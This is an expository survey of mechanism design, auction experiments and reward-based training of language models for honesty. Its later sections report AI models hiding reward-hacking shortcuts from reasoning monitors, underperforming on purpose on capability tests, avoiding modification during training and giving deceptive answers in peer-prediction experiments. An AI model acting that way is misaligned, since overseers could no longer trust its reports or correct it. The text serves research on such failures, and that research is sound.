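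With repetition, people may learn to overbid by similar amounts rather than to stop overbidding. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examined Kagel and Levin's data and found that people overbid just as often over time, but the amounts became more alike and the item went to high-value bidders more reliably. If everyone overbids by a dollar, the person with the highest value still wins, but pays a dollar more than if everyone had bid their true value.

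Multiplicative weights thus leads to prices below the truthful price, while human bidding leads to prices above it. The programs in Kolumbus and Nisan's model could not bid above their values, so the low bidder could only err downwards. People could err in either direction and mostly bid too high. In both cases, bids near the truthful one earn almost as much as it does, so bidders have little incentive to move from where they started.

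### A mechanism that punishes every misreport

If ties are the problem, people should be more truthful under a mechanism with fewer ties. Saijo and colleagues tested this in experiments on secure implementation, the standard that rules out unwanted equilibria. *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation", Saijo and Yamato, 2007) gives the full design.

One group played the pivotal mechanism, a version of the Clarke and Groves scheme for deciding whether to carry out a project such as a bridge. Two players report what the project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the reports add up to zero or more. A player whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the harm this does to the other player. The true values were −6 and 8, so the project should go ahead. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, but 327 of the 625 possible pairs of reports are Nash equilibria, and in 165 of those the project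 is wrongly rejected.

The players even have a shared reason to prefer that the project be wrongly rejected. If both are truthful, the project brings them a combined benefit of 2, but the second player pays a tax of 6 to the organizer, so together they end up 4 worse off than if nothing had been built.

The other group chose the size of a public facility. Each player reported an ideal size, the mechanism built the average of the two reports, and transfers adjusted the payoffs. For a player whose true ideal is 12 and who reports r₁ while the other reports r₂, the payoff is

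−[(r₁ − 12)² + (r₂ − 12)²]/2.

The player controls only the first squared term, so a misreport of d lowers the player's payoff by d²/2 whatever the other player does. The incentive has the same form as the Brier score. The experimenters rounded the payoffs, which created a few ties between neighbouring reports, but truth-telling by both players remained the only equilibrium.

The subjects saw payoff tables instead of the rules, so that complicated instructions would not confuse them. Students in Tokyo played eight rounds and students at Purdue University played ten, with a new partner each time. Each mechanism produced 180 pairs of decisions.

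| Result | Pivotal mechanism | Secure mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Both players chose a dominant strategy | 90 (50%) | 146 (81%) |
| Another equilibrium, right decision | 60 | No such equilibrium |
| Another equilibrium, wrong decision | 1 | No such equilibrium |
| Not an equilibrium | 29 | 34 |

Under the pivotal mechanism, the project failed in 30 cases, or one in six. The pair of players had reached an equilibrium in only one of these, so bad equilibria were not the mechanism's main problem. Most departures from the dominant strategies tied with them in payoff and still led to the right decision. The secure mechanism differs from the pivotal one in that it has a single equilibrium and mistakes lower a player's payoff. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences, so we cannot tell which helped more.

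How the mechanism is presented to subjects also matters a great deal. *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011) summarizes earlier experiments with the pivotal mechanism. In one by Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, fewer than 10% of subjects reported their true values, and they didn't improve over time. Kawagoe and Mori gave subjects detailed payoff tables in addition to the rules, and nearly half played the dominant strategy. The 50% in the table above therefore comes from unusually favourable conditions.

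### Language models as bidders

Recent experiments replace the human subjects with language models. Training has already shaped how these models bid, so the experiments mostly measure their existing behavior, not what they would learn from a long series of payoffs. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that auction formats rank in the same order for language models as for people.

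Individual models can differ sharply under the same rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two small models in a strategy-proof mechanism, with a true value of 90 and 30 trials each. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100 and bid its true value once. The outcome was efficient in all 60 trials, so checking only who won would have missed the difference. In a first run, Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful than it was because the software recorded the first number in each reply as the bid, even when that number was part of the model's reasoning.

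In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), language models bid much better in second-price auctions when told that their bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay. The same hint might do less for people, since Kagel and Levin suggested that their subjects already expected a higher bid to win more often without much affecting the price, but didn't consider what they would gain from the extra wins. A similar hint helped the models in deferred acceptance, a method of matching people to places such as schools, where it is safe to rank one's true favourites first. The models' average ranking error fell from 4.2% to 0.2% when they were told that a rejection only redirects an applicant to another option. Such explanations work around the weak feedback, since a model that understands the rule doesn't have to discover it from payoffs.

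### Inferring values from advertisers' bids

In an advertising market, unlike in a laboratory experiment, researchers don't know what the item is worth to each bidder, so they cannot directly check whether bids are truthful. They usually assume that the bids form a Nash equilibrium and work out which values would make those bids optimal. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replaced equilibrium with the weaker assumption that advertisers have low regret, and applied the method to data from Microsoft's search advertising auctions.

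The method uses the definition of regret directly. Let v be the unknown value of a click. For each fixed bid b, the researcher reruns the recorded auctions and calculates how many more clicks the advertiser would have received, ΔP(b), and how much more it would have paid, ΔC(b). The advertiser's regret is at most ε if

v·ΔP(b) − ΔC(b) ≤ ε for every b.

Each fixed bid therefore puts a limit on v. Here is a made-up example with two alternatives.

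| Bidding | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | $150 |
| Fixed low bid | 60 | $60 |
| Fixed high bid | 130 | $240 |

The high bid would have brought 30 more clicks for $90 more, so an advertiser without regret must value a click at no more than $3. The low bid would have saved $90 and lost 40 clicks, so the value must be at least $2.25. If the researcher allows regret of $6 a day, the range widens to $2.10 to $3.20.

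A researcher cannot determine an advertiser's regret from bids alone, because regret depends on the value per click that the researcher is trying to infer. An advertiser with the record above might value clicks at $3 and have no regret, or value them at $4 and have regret of $30 a day. The researcher can use the data to calculate the smallest regret the advertiser could have at any value per click. If that minimum is large, the advertiser is not a successful no-regret learner. A small minimum is consistent with learning but doesn't prove it.

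This inference can be badly wrong for the Q-learning programs. Suppose a researcher observes two bidders in a first-price auction who both always bid 0.25, and assumes they have no regret. A bidder who valued the item at more than 0.35 would profit from outbidding the rival with 0.30, so the researcher would conclude that both values lie between 0.25 and 0.35. Both bidders actually value the item at 1, so the researcher would have mistaken suppressed bids for low values.

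Researchers can test the assumption that bidders have low regret when they know the bidders' values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) did so with laboratory data. Hartline writes that Nisan and Noti also developed a version of the method that treats values with lower regret as more likely, which gives a single estimate instead of a range. It predicted several sets of data from human subjects better than classical models did. Noti and Syrgkanis later applied a regret-based method to online advertising auctions, where it did better than classical methods at predicting how bids would respond to changes such as a different supply of slots.

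This is good evidence that low regret describes many bidders better than exact equilibrium does, at least for prediction. It is weaker evidence about truthfulness, because the search auctions in Microsoft's data use the generalized second-price rule, under which truthful bidding isn't a dominant strategy. Researchers can narrow the range of possible values by assuming low swap regret, as Hartline notes, but that is a stronger assumption about how advertisers learn.

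### Advertisers who report a target

Many advertisers now give the platform's bidding program a budget or a target, such as an average cost of $10 per sale, instead of choosing bids or even entering a value for each click. The program then bids in many auctions to get as many sales as it can within that limit. The question of truthfulness becomes whether advertisers do best by reporting their real budgets and targets.

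A second-price rule doesn't guarantee this, because such a program connects auctions that would otherwise be separate. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) traces the problem to the rule that the losing bid sets the winner's price, which is also what makes a single second-price auction truthful.

Suppose two advertisers compete for slots X and Y, and each wants as much value as possible without paying more in total than the slots it wins are worth to it. The first advertiser values X at 1 and Y at 1.5, while its rival values X at 2 and Y at 1. If the first advertiser bids its values, the rival can win both slots for 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Together they are worth 3 to the rival, so its program buys both, and the surplus of 1 on X covers the loss of 0.5 on Y.

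Now suppose the first advertiser raises its bid for X to 1.8. It still loses X, but the rival would now have to pay 3.3 for the two slots, which is more than they are worth to it, so its program gives up Y. The first advertiser wins Y for at most 1.5, which meets its own target. It therefore benefits from exaggerating its bid for X, even though each auction is truthful on its own.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) found in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* that neither second-price nor first-price auctions make it optimal for advertisers to report honestly to their bidding programs when the programs bid as well as they can. In some markets with two programs, an advertiser who reports a higher budget or a looser target wins fewer queries because the rival's program adjusts too. The advertiser then gains by misreporting.

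Advertisers again have an incentive to report honestly in first-price auctions if every program has to bid uniformly, which means multiplying the advertiser's value for each query by the same number. For example, an advertiser who reports a target of $10 per sale bids $10 times the expected number of sales from each query. Since the winner pays its own bid, every sale costs $10 on average, whatever the rivals do. If the advertiser's true target is $10 but it reports $12, it pays $12 per sale, which is too much. If it reports $8, it bids less for every query and wins fewer of them, provided the rivals' programs keep bidding at their own targets.

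This guarantee depends on restricting programs to uniform bidding. Uniform bidding is optimal only in truthful auctions, so in a first-price auction an advertiser could do better with a program that bids differently for each query. A platform can impose uniform bidding on the programs it runs, but it may have less control over other companies' bidding tools. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) extends the question to risk-averse or optimistic advertisers.

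These results assume that the programs reach an equilibrium for whatever budgets and targets the advertisers report. Rawat notes that public data from real automated auctions are scarce because most of the auctions are proprietary, so simulations have to supply much of the evidence. Rawat's pacing programs produced more revenue under first-price than second-price rules, the opposite of the result for contextual bandits. Budget pacing can also lower bids in a way that looks like collusion but only conserves the budget. In Rawat's simulations, a platform that responded by switching to second-price auctions, as the Q-learning results would suggest, would reduce its revenue further.

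## How gradient training departs from the learners in the proofs

Most bidders in the proofs keep a running total for every possible bid, including bids they never made. A language model trained by policy gradient learns only from the answers it produces, and each update changes parameters that the model also uses for other questions.

A payment rule can make honesty the best response without making the trained model honest. The payments work on a neural network as they would on a best responder only if, during training, the model sometimes answers honestly and earns more for those answers than for its others. What it learns must also carry over to questions outside the training set.

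### Honest answers that the model rarely gives

Suppose a model answers question x with answer a and earns reward r. Policy gradient then changes the model's parameters θ to

θ + η(r − b) ∇ log π(a | x),

where π(a | x) is the probability the model gave to that answer, b is the baseline and η is the step size. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the answer's log probability fastest.

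In the simplest case there is one question, and the model has a separate number for each answer, called a logit. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write out the average change in the logit of answer a as

η π(a) [u(a) − ū],

where u(a) is the average reward for that answer and ū is the average over all the answers the model currently gives. Multiplicative weights adds η u(a) instead, without the factor π(a). The factor appears because policy gradient learns about an answer only when the model gives it.

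Suppose an honest report has probability p = 0.001 and earns 0.1 more than the only alternative. Under replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights,

dp/dt = 0.1 p(1 − p).

Under policy gradient,

dp/dt = 0.2 p²(1 − p)².

Solving the two equations gives the time each method takes to raise the probability of honesty from its starting value p to one half. This time is 10 ln((1 − p)/p) for replicator dynamics and 5[1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] for policy gradient.

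| Starting probability of honesty | Replicator dynamics | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 66 |
| 1% | 46 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 5,060 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 50,100 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds 23 time units under replicator dynamics but multiplies the time by almost ten under policy gradient. Starting from 0.1%, policy gradient takes 5,060 units, and about half of that time is spent reaching 0.2%.

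An algorithm can remove this handicap by dividing each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it, as EXP3 does. The honest report still appears in only about one in a thousand samples, but its reward is multiplied by about a thousand. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that ordinary policy gradient cancels this correction, and that methods which keep it have noisier updates.

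With more than two answers, a mediocre one can delay learning the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, one of which starts with a probability of 94%. If the best action starts at 5% and the other at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards an inferior action and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape it. Training can be even slower on tasks with several steps. In a problem constructed in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021), the logit of the best action in one situation keeps falling until training has made enough progress in another.

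These calculations assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real network, rewarding one answer can also raise the probability of similar answers that the model has never given. This may make the model more or less honest, and the payment rule does not determine which.

### Payoffs that change during training

A learner in a game also has to respond when the other players change strategy. Hennes and colleagues tested this in matching pennies, where the learner wins 1 if it matches the opponent's choice of heads or tails and loses 1 otherwise. In their version, the learner also has a third option, which always loses. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always playing tails would earn an average of 0.2 a round.

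Multiplicative weights had roughly constant total regret however long the game lasted, while policy gradient's total regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switched, the policy gradient learner almost never played tails, so it was slow to discover that tails had become the better choice.

The theorems about no-regret and mean-based learners therefore don't cover plain policy gradient in general. In this game, tails overtakes heads in cumulative payoff 80% of the way through. A mean-based learner would switch at about that point and end with almost no regret.

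Policy gradient can also lose guarantees that hold for long-run averages. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, the average strategy converges to the Nash equilibrium under replicator dynamics, but Hennes and colleagues found that it does not under policy gradient. Their algorithm drops the factor π(a) from the update and has no regret in the simple settings they analyse, but it is less stable than policy gradient.

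### Behaviours that earn the same reward

When two bids always earn the same payoff, multiplicative weights leaves their relative odds unchanged, but policy gradient can shift them toward whichever bid was already more common.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied a model that behaves like a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only the weights. They proved that training drives the weights of policies that earn less than the maximum reward toward zero. Among policies that earn the maximum, the ratio of a more common policy's weight to a less common one's keeps growing.

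Suppose a model starts as a mixture of the three policies below, and the trainers can check every training question. The last two columns give each policy's approximate share after 30 time units.

| Policy | Reward | Starting share | Policy gradient | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 1 | 20% | 14% | 33% |
| Honest only when the answer can be checked | 1 | 40% | 84% | 67% |
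| Never honest | 0 | 40% | 2% | 0% |

The always-honest policy earns the full reward every time, but it becomes less likely relative to the other successful policy, which the model uses more often. This happens because policy gradient raises each policy's logit in proportion to how often the model uses that policy.

A mechanism designer would call the payments in this example strict, since every dishonest answer to a training question loses money. But strictness concerns single reports, and training selects among whole policies. Two policies that give the same reports on every training question receive the same payments, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

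### From training questions to other questions

Barzdukas and colleagues also built language models in which such a tie leads to a visible failure. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters on multiple-choice questions, each of which could be labelled A or B. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The trained model answered as each character about half the time.

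They then trained this model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On the same questions labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

The model had the ability to answer, because the questions were identical. Training on B alone had the reverse effect, and three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Another version used years as labels. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the underperformance for that year only, so a developer who kept retraining on current tasks would always be one year behind.

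Barzdukas and colleagues planted these policies and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. The experiment shows that correct rewards on one set of questions can make a model worse on another, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Incentives as selection pressure

One way to defend mechanism design in training is to treat a payment as selection pressure on policies, without claiming anything about what the model wants. This draws on Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the size of the punishment. A society can then reduce crime by changing those quantities, without improving anyone's character. It can similarly keep judges honest with good salaries and the threat of losing them.

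Suppose a model's proofs are right 30% of the time, and the graders cannot tell a plausible wrong proof from a right one. Each proof earns 1 and admitting defeat earns 0, so training favours confident proofs. Now add an auditor who catches half of the wrong proofs, at a penalty of 3 each. The average reward for offering a proof becomes

0.3 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4,

and training favours admitting defeat, provided the model sometimes does so. The argument works whether or not the model understands the penalty. The solver-auditor experiments in the next section apply this idea to coding.

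Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) rely partly on the same reasoning in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They use a peer prediction mechanism that scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. If all the models have the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. They infer from this that models are "incentivised to converge upon honest and informative policies" if trainers use the scores as rewards, or if the models themselves reason about how to maximize their scores.

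A model that reasons about how to maximize its score has the score as a goal, so the equilibrium is at least relevant to what it will do. Training on the scores doesn't require the model to have that goal, but showing that training converges to honesty would then take a separate argument, like the one for Correlated Agreement.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

The opposing view is that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. The robot may end up seeking tidy rooms rather than button presses, because training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. Similarly, people use contraception even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes.

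Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward. They typically assume that the learner tries every action often enough, including seizing the button. Real training doesn't explore that widely, so the problem of answers that the model never gives arises here too.

Whether reward is the optimization target in reinforcement learning is disputed. The writer Gwern, cited in a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that it is for a broad range of algorithms. Some of the disagreement is about what "target" means, since the quantity an algorithm raises during training need not be what the trained policy tries to raise. One argument against expecting agents to seek reward is that a robot learning from scratch has no concept of reward early in training. This argument is weaker for language models, which have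 read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about them.

The effect of incentive compatibility after training depends on whether the model pursues payments or has habits shaped by past payments. A model that pursues payments would respond to a truthful mechanism even on unfamiliar questions, but might lie once it inferred that its answers were not being scored. Habits might keep a model honest without any payment, but a bad habit might also persist under a mechanism that punishes it. AISI adds that a model that can detect it is being trained may act to avoid being modified. Policy gradient updates use only the answers the model gives, so such a model could protect a behaviour by never trying the alternative.

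### Modelling an AI system as a rational agent

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops the economic approach in full. It describes an AI system by its preferences, available actions and information, all unknown to the designer. The designer sets rewards that depend on the system's report about itself and on its later action. A good mechanism must make it optimal for the system to report honestly and then do as instructed.

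The main asymmetry in the model is that a capable system can fail a test on purpose, while a weak one cannot pretend to be strong. Suppose a developer gives more freedom to systems that pass harder tests. If more capable systems also have preferences closer to the developer's, they show what they can do to get the extra freedom, and the developer does as well as if it knew every system's type. If more capable systems have preferences further from the developer's, the developer would like to restrict them more, but they would then fail the tests deliberately. The best policy in that case is to give every system the same permissions, which makes the tests useless.

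Bergemann and colleagues interpret an AI system's "preferences" in three ways: as whatever training has reinforced, as a compact description of stable choices, or as a standard that competent agents in competitive markets should come to meet. For the second interpretation, they cite findings that GPT models often pass economists' tests of consistent choice and that larger models' choices fit a utility function better. They note that measured preferences can depend on the prompt.

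The model suits a finished system with stable aims better than one still in training. It adds the reward to a fixed preference, so a large enough reward can outweigh any bias. In gradient training, each reward changes the policy itself, so there is no fixed preference to outweigh. Under plain policy gradient, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as taking steps ten times as large, and it cannot reinforce an answer the policy never gives. Bergemann and colleagues describe their framework as static and leave learning over time to later work.

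### When nobody can check the answer

Critics of the selection-pressure view object that it assumes a trusted way to judge whether an answer was good. A developer who has such a check can design rewards and ignore the model's character, but where there is no check, rewards can't target good behaviour and the developer depends on how training generalizes. The critics add that, besides setting rewards, researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal computations.

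Defenders reply that character is a product of incentives, because evolution and social pressure made people honest. That may explain where character comes from, but it doesn't answer the objection. Evolution's record suggests that selection can produce aims quite different from what was selected for. A developer would still need some reason to expect that honesty learned on checkable questions extends to questions that can't be checked.

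The objection also applies to peer prediction. Because peer prediction needs no access to the truth, it lets trainers reward answers to more questions. But the model must still receive those rewards during training, and they cannot distinguish between policies that differ only on questions not used in training.

### The same incentive under different algorithms

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an available reward is enough to make a learner adopt the behaviour that earns it. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if the learner would adopt that behaviour with enough training, and *pursued* if the learner actually adopts it.

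In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues wanted a short-sighted agent that ignores the next round and defects. A basic policy gradient method that gave no weight to future rewards produced such an agent.

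They then added an outer loop that trained a population of agents side by side, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, and varied their learning rates. The reward table stayed the same, and each agent still learned only from its current reward. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, because the outer loop copied agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

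Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on the future also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeats its last move, so it mostly observes cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection. Its estimates for the two moves can then end up about equal, even though defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round. Outdated estimates similarly helped keep bids low in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions.

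In a second test, a model could make one number easier to predict later by deliberately making a bad prediction of another. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not do this, but adding the outer loop often led models to do it. Forecasts that influence their own outcomes raise the same issue, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn of the same danger when searching over training methods.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate the learners among several copies of the environment, so that each investment benefited a learner other than the one that made it. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its original level in most versions of the two tests. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop had increased both prediction accuracy and the drift in users' interests.

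The learners in these experiments were tiny, and the prisoner's dilemma agent had only one adjustable parameter. This makes the result easier to interpret, because the agents are unlikely to have failed for lack of capacity. An incentive that is obvious from the payoff table may have no effect under one learning algorithm and a large effect under another. This applies to incentives for honesty as well as to unwanted incentives.

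### A penalty on written reasoning

A recent accident at Google involved a much larger system. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of earning the reward without solving the task as intended. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

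Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46.

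In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote.

A model could avoid the penalty equally well by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them in its reasoning, and an unmentioned shortcut could still earn the reward for the task. The model already left about one in nine of its shortcuts unmentioned, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. Selection pressure can explain why the model stopped mentioning shortcuts without any intention to hide them. But a rational agent facing the same payoffs would have done the same, so the accident does not show whether reward becomes a goal. Google cites the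 accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

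## Experiments that score language models against peers or auditors

Several research groups have tried to reward honesty, which Google's penalty had accidentally discouraged. Some score a model's answers against other models' answers. Others reward a second model for finding the first model's mistakes, or reward the first model for admitting them.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, answer the same question under the peer prediction mechanism that Qiu and colleagues use. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of Bob's answer from the question alone, then again after reading Alice's answer. Alice's score is the natural logarithm of the second probability minus that of the first. If her answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, she scores about 0.92, and if it lowers the probability to 0.1, she scores about −0.69. Real answers are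 often hundreds of words long, so their probabilities are tiny, but the calculation is the same.

To test these scores in training, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question formed a pair. Finally, they trained the model they had fine-tuned on 120,000 such pairs by direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

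This restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on grades that a model gave each answer directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

The experiment did not run the game to equilibrium. The expert ranked the answers once, before training began, and the scores never changed as the model improved. The model was the only participant that was learning. A test of convergence would have to collect new answers from the updated models, score them against each other and repeat.

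The starting point was also favourable. Three of the four participants were honest, so many of the pairs probably contained an honest answer and the deceptive one, and training on them would mostly reverse the earlier fine-tuning. When Qiu and colleagues applied the same training to models that had not been taught to deceive, it barely changed them.

### When the score favours wrong answers

How strongly the score correlates with correct answers depends heavily on the expert. The table gives this correlation for experts of different sizes and for direct grading by models of the same sizes.

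| Parameters of expert or grader | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but with the 7B expert the correlation turned negative. Correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones, so training on those scores could make a model less accurate.

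Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of small experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, and so gains little from a witness and is harmed less by a lie than a weak juror who depends on the witness. This would explain why the score becomes less informative as the expert improves, but not why it turns negative. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers.

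The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied with the subject. It was 0.80 across subfields of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The method often ranked a deceptive copy of a model above an honest copy of the same model on individual questions, with the honest copy scoring higher on only 44% to 81% of them, depending on which models served as expert and participants. The method also worked on a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

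Their equilibrium theorem does not cover several participants deceiving together. They tested that case by varying the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows which side scored higher.

| Deceivers out of four | 7B expert | 360M expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | Honest |
| 2 | Deceptive | Honest |
| 3 | Deceptive | Mixed |

For a learner, the more relevant comparison is between its own score and the score it would have got by switching strategy alone. Qiu and colleagues made this comparison for the 360M expert and found that honesty scored higher overall, even with three deceivers. Learners facing that expert might therefore move towards honesty even if most of them started out deceptive. But the models in this test followed fixed prompts and did not learn. The deceivers also did not agree on a common lie, which would have made their answers easier to predict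 from one another.

### Several models learning together

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that updates several models at once. Shi Feng and Yiling Chen, who took part in it, had earlier worked on the convergence theorem for Correlated Agreement. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answered maths problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer served as the reference. For each earlier answer, a score r measured how much that answer raised its own model's log probability of the reference.

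The model then trained on its own answer with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), so an answer with r = 3 got a weight of 0.27 and one with r = −3 got 0.73. After five rounds, average accuracy had risen by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of maths problems.

Training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, and the weight is largest for answers that predict the reference worst. As written, the formula therefore reinforces disagreement with the group more than agreement, the opposite of what a peer prediction payment would do. The reference affects the updates only through this weight, although Feng and colleagues describe the larger updates as corrections towards the group's answer. Their comparisons suggest that majority voting and ordinary self-training do not explain the gains, which levelled off with repeated rounds. So the models learned something from working together,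 but the result is little evidence on whether paying models to predict their peers leads them to the truth.

### Ten rounds of Peer Elicitation Games

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Peer Elicitation Games, three models of about 7 billion parameters played a repeated game in which they judged another model's answers. Over ten rounds, a procedure adjusted each judge's label probabilities to raise its determinant-based reward. The procedure did not change the models' weights, so the adjustments applied only to the questions being judged.

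The next table gives accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. ARC covers school science, MMLU dozens of academic and professional subjects, and GPQA graduate-level science. The baselines are four ways of choosing each judge's answer without the game, followed by a majority vote.

| Test | Best baseline vote | Vote after the game | Best single judge before the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.61% | 91.78% | 90.43% |
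| ARC-Challenge | 78.03% | 87.01% | 82.91% |
| MMLU | 59.98% | 70.73% | 62.72% |
| GPQA | 18.08% | 22.54% | 17.41% |

The gain on MMLU is almost 11 points over the best baseline vote but only 8 over the best single judge, because the two weaker judges lowered the baseline votes' scores. On ARC-Easy, the gain over the best judge is just over one point. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, more than any method in the table.

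Chen and colleagues present these gains as evidence that the game elicits truthful reports. But a truthful judge reports its own judgement, and the results for individual judges on MMLU seem inconsistent with their doing so.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.72% | 68.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.38% | 69.04% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 46.23% | 68.71% |

A judge that goes from 42% to 69% without any change to its weights has probably not become more candid about what it already thought. It has taken on information from the other two. All three judges finished within a point of each other, as one would expect if they had pooled their opinions. (The text of the paper describes the Qwen judge as the one that started weakest and finished best. In the table, it started best on MMLU and finished last.)

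The payment rule itself encourages pooling. Suppose a peer labels four answers correct, correct, incorrect and incorrect, and a judge gives the same labels except that it calls the third answer correct. The determinant of their table of counts is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. If the judge changes its third label to match the peer's, the determinant becomes 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. If the other half of the batch has a positive determinant, this change doubles the judge's payment, whether or not the third answer is correct.

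The proof that truth-telling is optimal does not cover this change, because it assumes that a judge applies the same reporting rule to every answer. The experiment's procedure adjusts the labels for each answer separately, so it can move a judge closer to its peers on exactly the answers where they disagree.

Pooling opinions is useful. The vote after the game beat every individual judge's pre-game result on three of the four tests, and it came out ahead on GPQA too. But a simple average of the judges' probabilities might do as well, and none of the four baselines tests that. Pooling works best when judges make independent mistakes, and the theory assumes they do, but in this experiment one judge was the model that had generated the answers, and a second was also built on a Qwen model.

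### Why a good solver and an idle auditor cannot last

An auditor is rewarded for finding mistakes that peers might agree on. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to have an answer checked. The solver can answer as its designers want or bluff with a plausible wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the solver gains something extra by bluffing, since ordinary training often rewards answers that merely look good.

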